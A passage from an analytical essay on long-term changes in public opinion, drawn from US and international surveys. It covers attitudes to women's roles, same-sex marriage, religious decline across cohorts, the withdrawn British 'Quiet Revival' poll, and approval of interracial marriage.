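The order of the variables near the bottom means little, because chance alone produces an R above zero. If 30,000 people answered a question and nobody's views depended on year or cohort, Hout's 64 categories would still give an R of about 0.05. For the variable with the fewest answers, 3,476, it would be about 0.1. Attitudes to abortion and gun permits clearly moved less than attitudes to gay marriage, but the difference between ranks 237 and 251 may be due to chance.

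### Counting liberal and conservative trends

Hout also examined whether answers had become more liberal or more conservative. He called an answer liberal if self-described liberals gave it more often, and conservative if self-described conservatives did. He compared the most recently born tenth of respondents with the earliest-born tenth, and the latest surveys with the earliest.

| Direction of change | Attitudes, by cohort | Attitudes, by period | All variables, by cohort | All variables, by period |
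|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 62% | 51% | 60% | 48% |
| Conservative | 5% | 11% | 5% | 11% |
| No trend | 7% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| No political lean | 26% | 26% | 29% | 29% |

The article's abstract gives the figures for attitudes as if they applied to all the variables. The two sets of figures differ only slightly, and liberal trends far outnumber conservative ones in every column. The main conservative trends were growing support for military spending, growing confidence in military leaders and falling confidence in the media.

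These counts give a tiny change the same weight as a huge one. They also include related questions as separate items. Four variables concern a relative marrying someone of a particular ethnic group, and five concern the civil liberties of different kinds of speaker, so a general rise in tolerance would appear as several liberal trends. The definition of "liberal" is also broad enough to include falling confidence in banks.

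The 3% figure applies only to the questions in the GSS, which are not a neutral sample of human values, and a different set could give a different figure. Hout notes that the GSS covers the controversies of the early 1970s more thoroughly than later ones. The survey's board also drops questions whose trends have "topped out" or that no longer seem relevant. Dropping a question before it has run for twenty years can happen under this policy and would hide a large early change, but the policy also removes questions that nobody finds interesting any more. Survey designers also have little reason to ask about things on which nearly everyone agrees.

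### Do people know how much has changed?

In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) tested how accurate people's impressions of social change are in the United States. According to Mastroianni's own account, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, they asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed over the past fifty years, then looked for national polls that had repeated the same or a very similar question at least ten years apart. This gave them 51 questions, weighted towards subjects where people already expected change.

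Each of 943 participants then saw a random 20 of the 51 questions and estimated what percentage of Americans had given a particular answer in the earliest and the latest poll. On average, participants overestimated the change on 29 questions, underestimated it on 10, got the direction wrong on 10 and were right on only 2. The wrong-direction questions include some where people saw a change that had not happened or missed one that had.

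Participants got the direction of some changes wrong. Support for banning assault weapons had fallen from 58% to 48%, but they thought it had risen by about 10 points. They also thought the share of Americans who wanted to limit immigration had risen, but it had fallen from 42% to 35%.

Older people judged these changes no better than younger ones, even when they had lived through them, and supporters and opponents of a view made similar mistakes. Mastroianni and Dana suggest that people rely on a stereotype of a very conservative past and a much more liberal present. In a second study, participants overestimated the liberal shift, most of all on questions they saw as political. The stereotype fits the mistake about guns but not the one about immigration, where people wrongly saw a conservative shift. Mastroianni thinks Donald Trump's election may have misled them.

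Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed these data and reached a much more favourable conclusion about how accurately people perceive change. Across the 51 attitudes, perceived change correlated with actual change at 0.71. Two other American datasets, with 98 and 74 attitudes, gave correlations of 0.71 and 0.72. In one of them, participants only chose among options such as "much more likely to answer yes". Of the participants who thought an attitude had changed, 70% on average got the direction right.

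Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Mastroianni and Dana tested whether the average guess matched the polls. Each question drew about 370 pairs of guesses, so a miss of only a few points could count as an error. A correlation ignores errors of that kind if people still give higher figures for the attitudes that rose more. As a made-up example, suppose people's guess is always 10 points plus 0.6 times the true change:

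| True change | Guess |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 13 points |
| 15 points | 19 points |
| 45 points | 37 points |

People's guesses about how far attitudes have moved can all be wrong and still correlate perfectly with the actual changes, if they overestimate the smaller changes and underestimate the largest. Real guesses look somewhat like this. Participants exaggerated most changes, but Vartanova and colleagues found that they underestimated the fastest ones, including the change on gay marriage. Mastroianni and Dana had already found that people underestimated the change on interracial marriage.

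The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that people can tell large changes from small ones. Some attitudes gained support and others lost it, so anyone who knows which is which will get a high correlation without knowing the sizes of the changes. Suppose a quarter of attitudes rose by 5 points, a quarter rose by 15, a quarter fell by 5 and a quarter fell by 15. Someone who guessed a 10-point change in the right direction for each would reach a correlation of 0.89.

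Vartanova and colleagues also accept that people misjudged how opinion had changed on some subjects, including gun laws and climate change. They suggest that when people have few direct signs of what others think, they infer how opinion should have changed after events such as mass shootings. They have not yet tested this explanation, and all their samples were American.

People can also believe that morality has declined when surveys don't show it. PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023) reports that Mastroianni and colleagues examined 55 years of surveys in which people rated the morality of their contemporaries. The year of the survey explained less than 1% of the variance, so the ratings did not fall over time. But these ratings can't show that moral values stayed the same. If standards changed along with behaviour, each generation could have given its contemporaries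 the same ratings while judging them by different standards.

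## How much have views of gender roles and sexual morality changed?

Americans' attitudes to homosexuality and women's roles are among those that have changed most since the General Social Survey (GSS) began. Polls about women go back further, to a time when most Americans thought a wife should not have a paid job if her husband could support her.

### Women at work and in the White House

In 1936, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman "earning money in business or industry" if her husband could support her, and only 18% did. Approval had reached 55% by 1969 and was 88% in October 2025, when the polling firm YouGov repeated the question. YouGov's *Tracking Americans' opinion on women from the 1930s to today* also repeats a question from 1946, when nearly three quarters of Americans said a business cutting staff should lay off an efficient married woman before a less efficient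 married man. More than 70% now say the business should lay off the man first.

The best-known survey series asks whether people would vote for a woman for president. In 1937, Gallup asked whether they would do so "if she were qualified in every other respect", which implied that being a woman was itself a disqualification, and 33% said yes. The figure was still 33% in 1945. It rose to 48% in 1949, but by then Gallup was asking about "a generally well-qualified person for president who happened to be a woman", nominated by the respondent's own party. The new wording may have produced much of the jump, so 1949 is a safer starting point than 1937. Willingness passed 90% in 1999, peaked at 96% in 2011 and was 93% in 2020. Gallup's *Felonies, Old Age Heavily Count Against Candidates* puts it above 90% in January 2024, with little difference between the parties.

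Some of these answers may be insincere. In 1999, when over 90% of Americans told Gallup that they would vote for a woman, only 17% told another pollster that the country was ready for a woman president. Either many people gave Gallup the answer that sounded right, or they badly underestimated how many others would vote for a woman. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more skeptical that a woman will be president* (2026) concerns what people expect to happen in their lifetime. Such expectations can fall while willingness stays high, because someone who doubts that others will elect a woman may still be ready to vote for one.

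### Sexual norms, looser and stricter

Support for same-sex marriage has risen faster. According to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*, 27% of Americans in 1996 thought the law should give such marriages the same rights as traditional ones. Support was 42% in 2004, reached a majority for the first time in 2011, peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, and was 68% in 2025.

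GSS respondents rate various kinds of sex on a scale from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". Hout reports that in the early 1970s, 62% of people born before 1915 called sex before marriage always wrong, while 51% of people born in 1954 called it not wrong at all. Views of sex between people of the same sex hardened in the 1970s and 1980s, then softened quickly from about 1990.

Americans relaxed some sexual norms but became stricter about extramarital sex. The share who called it always wrong rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018. Attitudes to sex between teenagers softened, but much less than attitudes to premarital sex in general.

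On the bell-curve assumption, the shifts compare as follows:

| View | Earlier | Later | Shift in standard deviations | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A married woman may earn money | 18% (1936) | 88% (2025) | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Would vote for a woman president | 48% (1949) | 96% (2011) | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Same-sex marriages should be legal | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022) | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Extramarital sex is always wrong | 69% (1976) | 84% (2018) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

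Opinion on same-sex marriage moved about twice as fast as opinion on working wives, but over a much shorter time, so opinion on working wives has changed more in total. The figure for a woman president is unreliable because support ends so close to 100% that the fall from 96% to 93% alone would count as more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Replacement or persuasion?

Hout's regressions show how differently these changes came about. All the figures are shares of variance.

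| Attitude in the GSS | Cohort and year together | Added by cohort | Added by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 16% | 5% | 5% |
| Whether same-sex relations are wrong | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| The man as breadwinner | 12% | 8% | 1% |
| Women's fitness for politics | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Whether premarital sex is wrong | 10% | 8% | 0.5% |

Each cohort born up to 1966 rejected the male-breadwinner arrangement more firmly than the one before, and later cohorts have hardly differed from one another. Hout concludes in his 2020 report that cohort replacement drove most of the change while it lasted. Some of the change in views on women in politics overlaps with changes in the makeup of the US population. When Hout adjusts for education, immigration and other background characteristics, cohort and year explain only about half as much of the variance in these views as before. The same adjustment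 makes almost no difference for views on same-sex marriage.

Attitudes to premarital sex are the clearest case of change through generational replacement. Hout found no significant change within cohorts, so people largely kept the view they had formed when young. Cohorts born after 1954 were not much more accepting than the baby boomers. The average kept moving for decades because the boomers and their successors replaced people born around 1900.

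Opinion on a woman president changed in a different way. Jones and Moore, in *Generational Differences in Support for a Woman President*, report that young and old hardly differed from the late 1950s to the early 1960s, with about four in ten opposed in every age group. By 1971 support had risen in all age groups, though least among the oldest. In 2003, 75% of people aged 65 and over said they would vote for a woman. Nearly all of them were already adults around 1960, so opposition in those cohorts had fallen from roughly 40% to 25% at most. Support among younger Americans was close to 90%, so the replacement of older generations by younger ones also contributed, but only after their views had diverged. Women did not lead the change, since in 1969 only 49% of them said they would vote for a woman, compared with 58% of men.

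Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose by 19 points between 2004 and 2016. The replacement of older generations by younger ones cannot have been the main cause. Only about a fifth of American adults are under 30, so only about a fifth of the adult population was new in those twelve years. If nobody had changed their mind, support among the new adults would have had to be about 95 points higher than among the people who had died to produce that rise.

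Hout's results on same-sex relations suggest that roughly three quarters of the shift came from people changing their minds and the rest from younger cohorts replacing older ones. People born in 1990 were about one standard deviation more accepting than people born in 1906, or 0.12 for every ten years of birth. Within cohorts, acceptance rose by one standard deviation between 1990 and 2018, or 0.36 per decade. If the average American's year of birth advances by about ten years each decade, replacement added 0.12 standard deviations per decade and changes of mind added 0.36. The sum, 0.48, is close to the 0.45 in Gallup's marriage series.

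Crediting cohort replacement with the whole difference in views between new adults and the people who died would increase its share of the change. Hout's 2020 report gives replacement the leading role in the growing acceptance of sexual minorities, and describes only a modest rise in support for same-sex marriage within cohorts. This is hard to reconcile with his later results, in which survey year and birth cohort matter equally, or with how fast support rose in Gallup's polls.

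Timing probably explains much of the contrast between views of same-sex relations and views of premarital sex. The baby boomers formed their views of premarital sex during the sexual revolution, when their parents' views were already settled, and neither generation had much reason to reconsider afterwards. Few Americans of any age accepted same-sex relations in the early 1970s. The debate over same-sex marriage came later and went on for some twenty years in courts, election campaigns and families, where people of all ages heard it. Pontus Strimling, who studies how norms change, argues in Nautilus that good arguments shift public opinion only if people are discussing the issue. This explanation fits the cohort data, but the surveys did not record who had heard which arguments.

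### Sexual norms in other countries

In *Emancipating Sexuality* (2015), Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel looked for similar changes in the World Values Survey (WVS), using the "choice" part of Welzel's index, which covers homosexuality, abortion and divorce. The average across 93 societies was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Bangladesh scored 0.03 and Sweden 0.80.

Fifty societies had data spanning ten years or more. The index rose by 0.10 over an average of 17 years, or about 0.2 standard deviations per decade. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 societies and fell by more than 0.05 in five. In eleven rich societies surveyed in both 1981 and 2008, it rose by 0.20, twice as much as support for gender equality rose on a similar scale. The standard deviation includes differences between countries, so the shifts would be somewhat larger measured against the spread of views within one country.

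The index can hide differences between its items. In the United States, for example, attitudes to abortion barely moved while attitudes to homosexuality changed enormously. The index also ends before the steepest part of the American rise. Still, countries moved in the same direction, but at such different speeds that they grew further apart on homosexuality. Younger cohorts were more permissive than older ones in all ten of Welzel's culture zones, but the gap was smallest in the Islamic East, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indic East.

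Alexander and colleagues explain this by arguing that freedom becomes more useful as people live longer, have fewer children and get more schooling, because they then have more choices to make. In their data, acceptance rose mainly where people also became less religious. It did not rise in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, where religion revived after communism. This correlation between changes in the same surveys doesn't show whether weaker religion loosened sexual norms or the reverse.

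### New values, or old values in new places?

Americans' attitudes to same-sex marriage changed by 1.2 standard deviations, but their values may have changed less. Most people already cared about fairness and about not harming others. On one account, they came to apply these values to a group they had left out.

Americans became stricter about extramarital sex, and this exception supports this account. If they had simply come to value sexual freedom more, they should have become more lenient about affairs too. An affair usually deceives and hurts a spouse, whereas a same-sex marriage has no comparable victim.

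Answers about women's roles also suggest that an attitude can change without a change in the broader outlook behind it. In 1993, 86% of Americans approved of a married woman earning money even if her husband could support her. Yet in a Gallup poll that year, 43% agreed that it was generally better for society if the man was "the achiever outside the home" and the woman looked after home and family. Many people must have accepted wives' jobs while still preferring the traditional arrangement. Similarly, in the WVS, individuals' acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlates at only 0.33 with their support for gender equality and at 0.25 with valuing independence in children, so these views are far from expressing a single underlying value.

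Strimling and his colleagues turned the account into a predictive theory that sorts moral arguments into two groups. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion should gain support if its supporters can use the first group and its opponents must rely on the second. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes the team's 2019 study of 74 issues in the United States. Supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity, so opinion moved fast. Euthanasia and a ban on pornography have strong arguments on both sides, so opinion moves slowly. The same reasoning applies to abortion, where arguments about harm and fairness don't clearly favour either side.

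To measure an opinion's "argument advantage", the researchers give people a list of general arguments, such as that someone is acting unfairly. People tick the ones that support their own view and the ones they think opponents would use. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers take the share who ticked it in favour of the opinion and subtract the share who ticked it against. They then average the results to get a score between −1 and 1. Supporters and opponents of an opinion produce nearly the same score.

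Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used this score to make forecasts. With p for the share of people who hold an opinion, their formula is approximately:

yearly change in ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.24 × argument advantage

An opinion held by half the population would reach 67% after ten years if it had an advantage of 0.3. An advantage of about 0.3 would also be enough to raise support for same-sex marriage from 27% to 71% in 26 years.

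The researchers published their forecasts before the 2021 General Social Survey (GSS) data came out, and correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of 60 items. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 5.7 points for a forecast of no change. Their forecasts on homosexuality were much better, with errors of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for no change. They got the direction right for 76% of items when they left out 14 connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, but they decided to exclude these after seeing the results. The switch from personal interviews to the web in 2021 may also have caused some of the errors.

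*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) provides a wider test, comparing argument advantages with trends on 33 issues in 94 societies. Argument advantages predicted the direction and relative speed of change worldwide, and more strongly in societies where people rely more on considerations of harm, fairness and liberty. The argument scores came only from participants in Greece and the United States, and many of the national trends are based on just two surveys.

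The theory also says how conservatives come to change their minds. In the group's model, the change among conservatives in each period is:

d × s × q × (l − c)

Here d is the chance that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion, s is the chance that an argument they find relevant persuades them, and q is the share of liberals in the population. The shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion are l and c. If both start at 50%, the formula gives zero, so conservatives initially stay where they are. Liberals move first, because only arguments for the favoured opinion persuade them. Conservatives then hear those arguments more often and follow. American opinion on same-sex marriage moved in this order, with a majority of Democrats in favour from 2004 and a majority of Republicans only in 2021. But the model can't account for the later fall in Republican support,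 because it has conservatives moving towards liberals as long as they lag behind.

Some direct evidence suggests that arguments work this way. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, and arguments about authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. Earlier experiments had given mixed results.

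However, people may choose their arguments to suit opinions they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports that Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found people often using claims of harm strategically in debates about women's bodily autonomy. If people do this generally, an argument advantage may partly reflect which side is already winning. Strimling and colleagues measured the arguments only after most of the change in views on homosexuality had taken place, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether the advantages stay the same over time. In the 1970s, people may have found more of the arguments that homosexuality is harmful believable. If so, beliefs about the facts changed, and the theory is wrong to treat the arguments as fixed.

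The theory also assumes that each person's sensitivity to the different kinds of argument stays the same, so it can't show that values stayed the same. Someone who stops caring about purity has changed a value, even if fairness mattered to them all along. Gallup's 2025 figures suggest that some people's values changed and others' stayed the same. Among Americans who attend religious services weekly, a third supported same-sex marriage, but only 24% considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable. At least 9% of this group therefore supported a legal right to something they didn't consider morally acceptable, which looks like fairness applied to a new group. Among all adults the two figures were much closer, at 68% and 64%. Most supporters probably see nothing wrong with the relationships, and the poll can't show whether they gave up an old value or never thought it applied.

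## How much has religion declined from one generation to the next?

Americans who attend religious services every week are half as likely as the average adult to support same-sex marriage, and their share of the population has been shrinking for decades. The size of the decline in religion as a whole depends on what researchers measure. Attendance is a behaviour, affiliation is a label people give themselves, and belief in God is a view about what exists. The importance people give to religion in their lives is the closest of these measures to a value.

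People with no religious affiliation may still believe in God. Deseret News (2025) reports that 92% of unaffiliated people in Brazil say they do, compared with 10% in Sweden. A fall in affiliation in Brazil would therefore be poor evidence of a fall in belief.

### Fast and slow declines in the United States

When Gallup first asked Americans in 1937 whether they belonged to a house of worship, 73% said they did. Christianity Today (2021) reports that membership stayed near 70% for much of the time after that and began to fall after 1999. Gallup's three-year averages, published by The Washington Times (2021), were 69% for 1998–2000, 62% for 2008–2010 and 49% for 2018–2020. On the bell-curve assumption, membership fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in the first sixty years and by 0.5 in the next twenty. Gallup's early samples were unrepresentative, so the small early fall may not be real.

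Voas and Chaves (2015), in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?*, collect other measures, which changed at very different speeds:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Points per decade | Standard deviations per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a house of worship (Gallup) | 69% (1998–2000) | 49% (2018–2020) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Never attends services | 13% (1990) | 26% (2014) | 5 | 0.2 |
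| Has no religious affiliation | 3% (1957) | 20% (2012) | 3 | 0.2 |
| Takes the Bible literally | about 40% (mid-1980s) | just over 30% (mid-2010s) | 3 | 0.1 |
| Believes in God | 99% (1950s) | 91% (2014) | 1 | 0.2 |

In percentage points, membership fell seven or eight times as fast as belief in God, but in standard deviations the two declines are much closer. The belief figure is the least reliable because it is so close to 100%. The 91% counted as believers include people who believe only in a "Higher Power", or only some of the time.

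### Less religious from the start

Voas and Chaves wanted to know whether people had abandoned religion as adults or had never been as religious as their parents. They regressed each measure on survey year and year of birth. They calculated the change due to cohort replacement by multiplying the birth-year coefficient by the rise in the population's average year of birth, and the change within cohorts by multiplying the survey-year coefficient by the length of the series. To keep immigration from affecting the results, they included only people born in the country. In Britain, they used white respondents as the nearest substitute.

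| Measure | Change from replacement, in points | Change within cohorts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, affiliation, 1983–2013 | −21.3 | about +1 |
| Britain, monthly attendance, 1983–2013 | −8.2 | about +1 |
| Australia, affiliation, 1971–2011 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| New Zealand, affiliation, 1986–2013 | −14.9 | −13.4 |
| Canada, affiliation, 1985–2012 | −8.5 | −6.3 |
| Canada, religious or spiritual beliefs very important, 2003–2012 | −4.8 | −1.3 |
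| United States, monthly attendance, 1988–2014 | −9.1 | about 0 |

Britain is the clearest case. About 30% of people born before the First World War attended services at least monthly, compared with about 7% of the youngest adults. Attendance within most cohorts barely changed over thirty years. Belief in God, with or without doubts, fell by more percentage points, from 58.5% among Britons born between 1905 and 1924 to 17.2% among those born in the late 1980s.

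Ageing could have made people more religious while changes in society made them less so, hiding both trends. Voas and Chaves think it implausible that these effects would cancel out for thirty years in several countries. They add that if the effects had steadily cancelled out, the cohorts would be evenly spaced in religiosity, but the gaps between them vary. Large hidden trends are therefore unlikely, though small ones are possible.

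The claim that people keep the religion of their youth fits Britain well, but New Zealand and the United States only in part. Nearly half of New Zealand's decline in affiliation took place within cohorts. In the United States, strong religious affiliation rose by about 10 points in every cohort between roughly 1978 and 1988, which partly hid the effect of replacement. Pew Research Center (2025) attributes much of the longer American decline to replacement but also finds that every cohort grew less religious as it aged. Sociologists still dispute whether the most intensely religious Americans are becoming fewer.

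Upbringing probably explains much of the difference between cohorts. In the General Social Survey (GSS), 72% of Americans born before 1935 said they attended services nearly every week at age 11 or 12, compared with 58% of those born since 1965. Between the same cohorts, their mothers' attendance fell only from 61% to 56%, and their fathers' from 48% to 41%. If people remember their childhoods accurately, parents' attendance fell less than their children's.

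### Attendance, then importance, then affiliation

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that most countries lose religion in the same order. Younger cohorts give up weekly attendance first because it takes the most time, then stop finding religion important, and finally stop identifying with a religion. Parents who still teach religion but no longer practise it may speed up the decline, because children are more likely to adopt beliefs that adults put effort into practising.

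The researchers compared adults under 40 with older adults, using Pew surveys from 111 countries between 2008 and 2023. In Senegal, a very religious country, the two groups differed only in attendance, while in Denmark, one of the most secular, they differed mainly in affiliation. The same order of decline, with attendance falling before affiliation, appeared in 58 countries in the latest round of the World Values Survey (WVS) and its European counterpart, and in 17 countries that those surveys had covered at least five times.

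To test the order, the researchers gave each country a secularity score, *s*, and fitted a falling curve for each measure:

share who are religious = 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − b)))

Here *b* is the midpoint, the score at which half the population is still religious by that measure, and *a* is the steepness of the fall. Among younger people, the midpoint for attendance came 0.38 before the midpoint for importance and 1.35 before the midpoint for affiliation.

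This order doesn't require three separate declines. Suppose that people vary along a single scale of religiosity, and that weekly attendance takes a high position on it while affiliation takes only a low one. In the following made-up example, younger people are half a standard deviation less religious than older people on every measure:

| | Attend weekly | Find religion very important | Identify with a religion |
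|---|---|---|---|
| Religious country, older people | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| Religious country, younger people | 40% | 63% | 94% |
| Secular country, older people | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Secular country, younger people | 4% | 9% | 40% |

The gap between generations is largest for attendance in the religious country and for affiliation in the secular one, although the underlying shift is the same everywhere. The estimates by Stolz and colleagues are consistent with this reading. Younger people's midpoints came earlier than older people's by 0.16 for attendance, 0.16 for importance and 0.20 for affiliation. The order in which the measures decline may be real, but it is weak evidence that people keep the same regard for religion while attendance falls.

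The evidence over time is also more limited than the evidence across countries. The surveys cover forty years of a process that the researchers estimate takes close to 250, so they had to assume that religious countries today will follow the path of secular ones. Majority-Muslim countries show only the first two steps of the sequence, and no African country has reached the middle of it.

### Countries that don't fit

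In Russia, Serbia, Georgia, Tajikistan and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, the young are about as religious as the old, and sometimes more so. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to communist governments having suppressed religion and nationalism having helped revive it after 1990. They admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which are traditionally Catholic or Protestant, fit the model fairly well despite their communist past.

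South Africa became more religious on all three measures. In Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, the gaps between age groups are very small or reversed, which Stolz and colleagues take to mean that decline has not yet begun. Their theory is hard to refute, at least until those countries grow richer, because it can classify any country without a decline as one where decline hasn't started.

Birth rates can also offset the loss of religion. If a population is split equally between religious and secular families, and religious families have three children on average while secular families have one and a half, two thirds of the children grow up religious. Even if a quarter of them leave their religion, half of the next generation is still religious. Something like this has happened in Israel, where very religious Jews have more children than secular ones. Because the most religious countries have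 the highest fertility, Stolz and colleagues expect that the world could become more religious for some time, even if religion declines within most countries.

### A pause in the United States

Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24 found that 69% of Americans identified with a religion, down from 83% in 2007 and 77% in 2014. But the decline seems to have paused before that study. Pew's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026) reports affiliation of 71% in 2020 and 70% in 2026. Over the same years, the share of people praying daily went from 48% to 47%, and the share calling religion very important went from 45% to 44%. PRRI (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 40,000 adults in 2025 and also found almost no change from the previous year.

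A six-year pause is too short to show that generational decline has ended. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 83% of the oldest adults identified with a religion, compared with 55% of those born between 1995 and 2002. About a tenth of the adult population is replaced every six years. If affiliation is 28 points lower among new adults than among the people who die, overall affiliation should fall by about three points in that time, and sampling error could hide part of the drop. The pause can last only if new cohorts are more religious than the last few, or if people become more religious as they age.

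The youngest adults give some reason to expect the former. In Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys, 41% of people born between 2004 and 2008 attended services at least monthly, compared with 27% of those born between 2000 and 2003 and 33% of older adults. However, only 34% of the youngest group prayed daily, compared with 48% of older adults. RELEVANT's *Pew* notes that the youngest group had just 443 respondents, so its attendance could be anywhere from about 35% to 47%. A smaller bump of this kind appeared in 2014, and Pew says such bumps have tended to fade. In the American Bible Society's 2026 poll, however, monthly attendance among Generation Z Christians had fallen from 46% to 42% in two years, as reported in Christian Today's *US churches healthier than expected despite ‘massive discipleship gap’*.

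### The withdrawn British revival

In 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on YouGov polls. It claimed that monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. YouGov drew its respondents from people who sign up to answer surveys for rewards.

Surveys with random samples showed no revival of Christianity among young adults in the U.K. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compares two of them. In the British Social Attitudes survey, 8% of people aged 18 to 34 were churchgoing Christians in 2018, and 6% were in 2024. In the much larger Labour Force Survey, the share of that age group who identified as Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025.

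The Bible Society withdrew its report on 26 March 2026. Its chief executive, Paul Williams (2026), said in *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report* that YouGov had failed to activate important quality controls. ZENIT's *A major survey on the revival of faith among young people* (2026) explains that these controls remove duplicate entries, respondents outside the country, and careless or automated answers. YouGov admitted that some respondents had been fraudulent.

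A modest number of bogus survey respondents can make it look as if religion is reviving when few people actually attend services. If 6% of genuine young respondents attend monthly, and half of the bogus ones claim to, a sample with 23% bogus respondents will show about 16% attending monthly.

The society still sees signs of growing interest, including a 106% rise in Bible sales over six years. Baptisms of teenagers and adults in the Church of England also rose, from 7,800 in 2024 to 8,700 in 2025. These may be real changes, but they involve few people. The Church had 1.02 million regular worshippers in 2024, slightly more than in 2023 but fewer than the 1.11 million in 2019, according to Nation.Cymru's *Poll showing ‘significant rise’ in churchgoing pulled over bogus respondents*. In Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, Williams says the society will repeat the survey later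 in 2026 with the safeguards it lacked.

### How many generations does it take?

Suppose a country counts as mostly religious when 75% of people are religious by some measure, and as mostly not religious when 25% are. On the bell-curve assumption, these two levels are 1.35 standard deviations apart. The British figures on belief in God imply a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations between people born ten years apart. At that rate, the change from mostly religious to mostly not would span about 84 years of births, or nearly three 30-year generations.

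Americans have moved more slowly. In 2014, 68% of those aged 65 and over had no doubt that God exists, compared with 45% of those aged 18 to 30. This implies a decline of about 0.12 standard deviations per decade of birth, so the same change would take nearly four generations. The estimate assumes that the whole gap between young and old is due to when they were born, which is reasonable because Voas and Chaves found few signs that belief changes with age.

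Stolz and colleagues estimate that 250 years, or about eight generations, pass between the first decline in attendance and the last decline in affiliation. Any single measure moves through the middle of its range much faster.

Sexual norms are the moral views most closely tied to religion, but religious decline explains little of their change directly. About a quarter of Americans attend church weekly. If a third of them support same-sex marriage and 68% of all adults do, support among everyone else must be about 80%. If the share of weekly churchgoers had fallen by as much as 15 points since 1996, that alone would account for about 7 points of the 41-point rise in national support. Falling religiosity may also have changed the views of people who still attend, and some people may have left their churches because they disagreed with them about homosexuality. Over the same period, opinion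 on abortion hardly moved, and Americans became stricter about extramarital sex.

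## Did racial prejudice decline, or did people stop admitting to it?

Opinion on marriage between Black and white Americans has moved even further than opinion on same-sex marriage. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of such marriages, and in July 2021, 94% did. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) counts this among the largest shifts in opinion the firm has recorded. But open prejudice has become shameful, which gives people a strong reason to hide their views on race.

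### From 4% to 94%

Gallup has changed the words for the two groups as usage changed:

| Year | Approve | Groups named in the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | "white and colored people" |
| 1968 | 20% | "whites and non-whites" |
| 1978 | 36% | "whites and non-whites" |
| 1983 | 43% | Blacks and whites |
| 1994 | 48% | Blacks and whites |
| 1997 | 64% | Blacks and whites |
| 2013 | 87% | Blacks and whites |
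| 2021 | 94% | Black people and white people |

The early wordings come from a table in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007). The accompanying text gives "whites and non-whites" for 1958 as well. Whichever wording was used, 94% disapproved that year, so a different phrase would hardly have made the answers much more favorable.

On the bell-curve assumption, the rise from 4% to 94% is a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations in 63 years, or about 0.5 per decade. That is close to the speed of the change on same-sex marriage, but it continued for more than twice as long. Because the first and last percentages are so near 0% and 100%, small errors in them noticeably change the estimate. If the true figure for 1958 was 6%, the shift would be 3.1 standard deviations.

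Approval rose 16 points between September 1994 and early 1997, far too fast for younger cohorts replacing older ones to explain. Some of the increase came from people who had previously given no opinion, a group that shrank from 15% to 9%. The 1994 poll lasted three days and the 1997 poll eight weeks, so this difference in survey design may also have contributed.

Much of the later change also happened within cohorts. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, and most were under 50. In 1991, approval was 64% among people under 30 and 56% among those aged 30 to 49. Approval in these cohorts rose from about 60% to 91% by 2021, or 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the country as a whole. About two thirds of the shift since 1991 therefore came from people changing their answers. They may have changed their minds or learned which answer was acceptable.

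The growing diversity of the population explains little of the rise in Gallup's series, because approval among white Americans alone went from 4% to 93%. It matters more for some questions in the General Social Survey (GSS). Four racial attitudes are among the 25 variables that changed most in Hout's analysis. Cohort and year explain 12% of the variance in views on whether white people have a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods, but only 6% after adjusting for education, immigration and other background characteristics. For objections to a relative marrying a Black person, the same adjustment lowers the share only from 12% to 8%.

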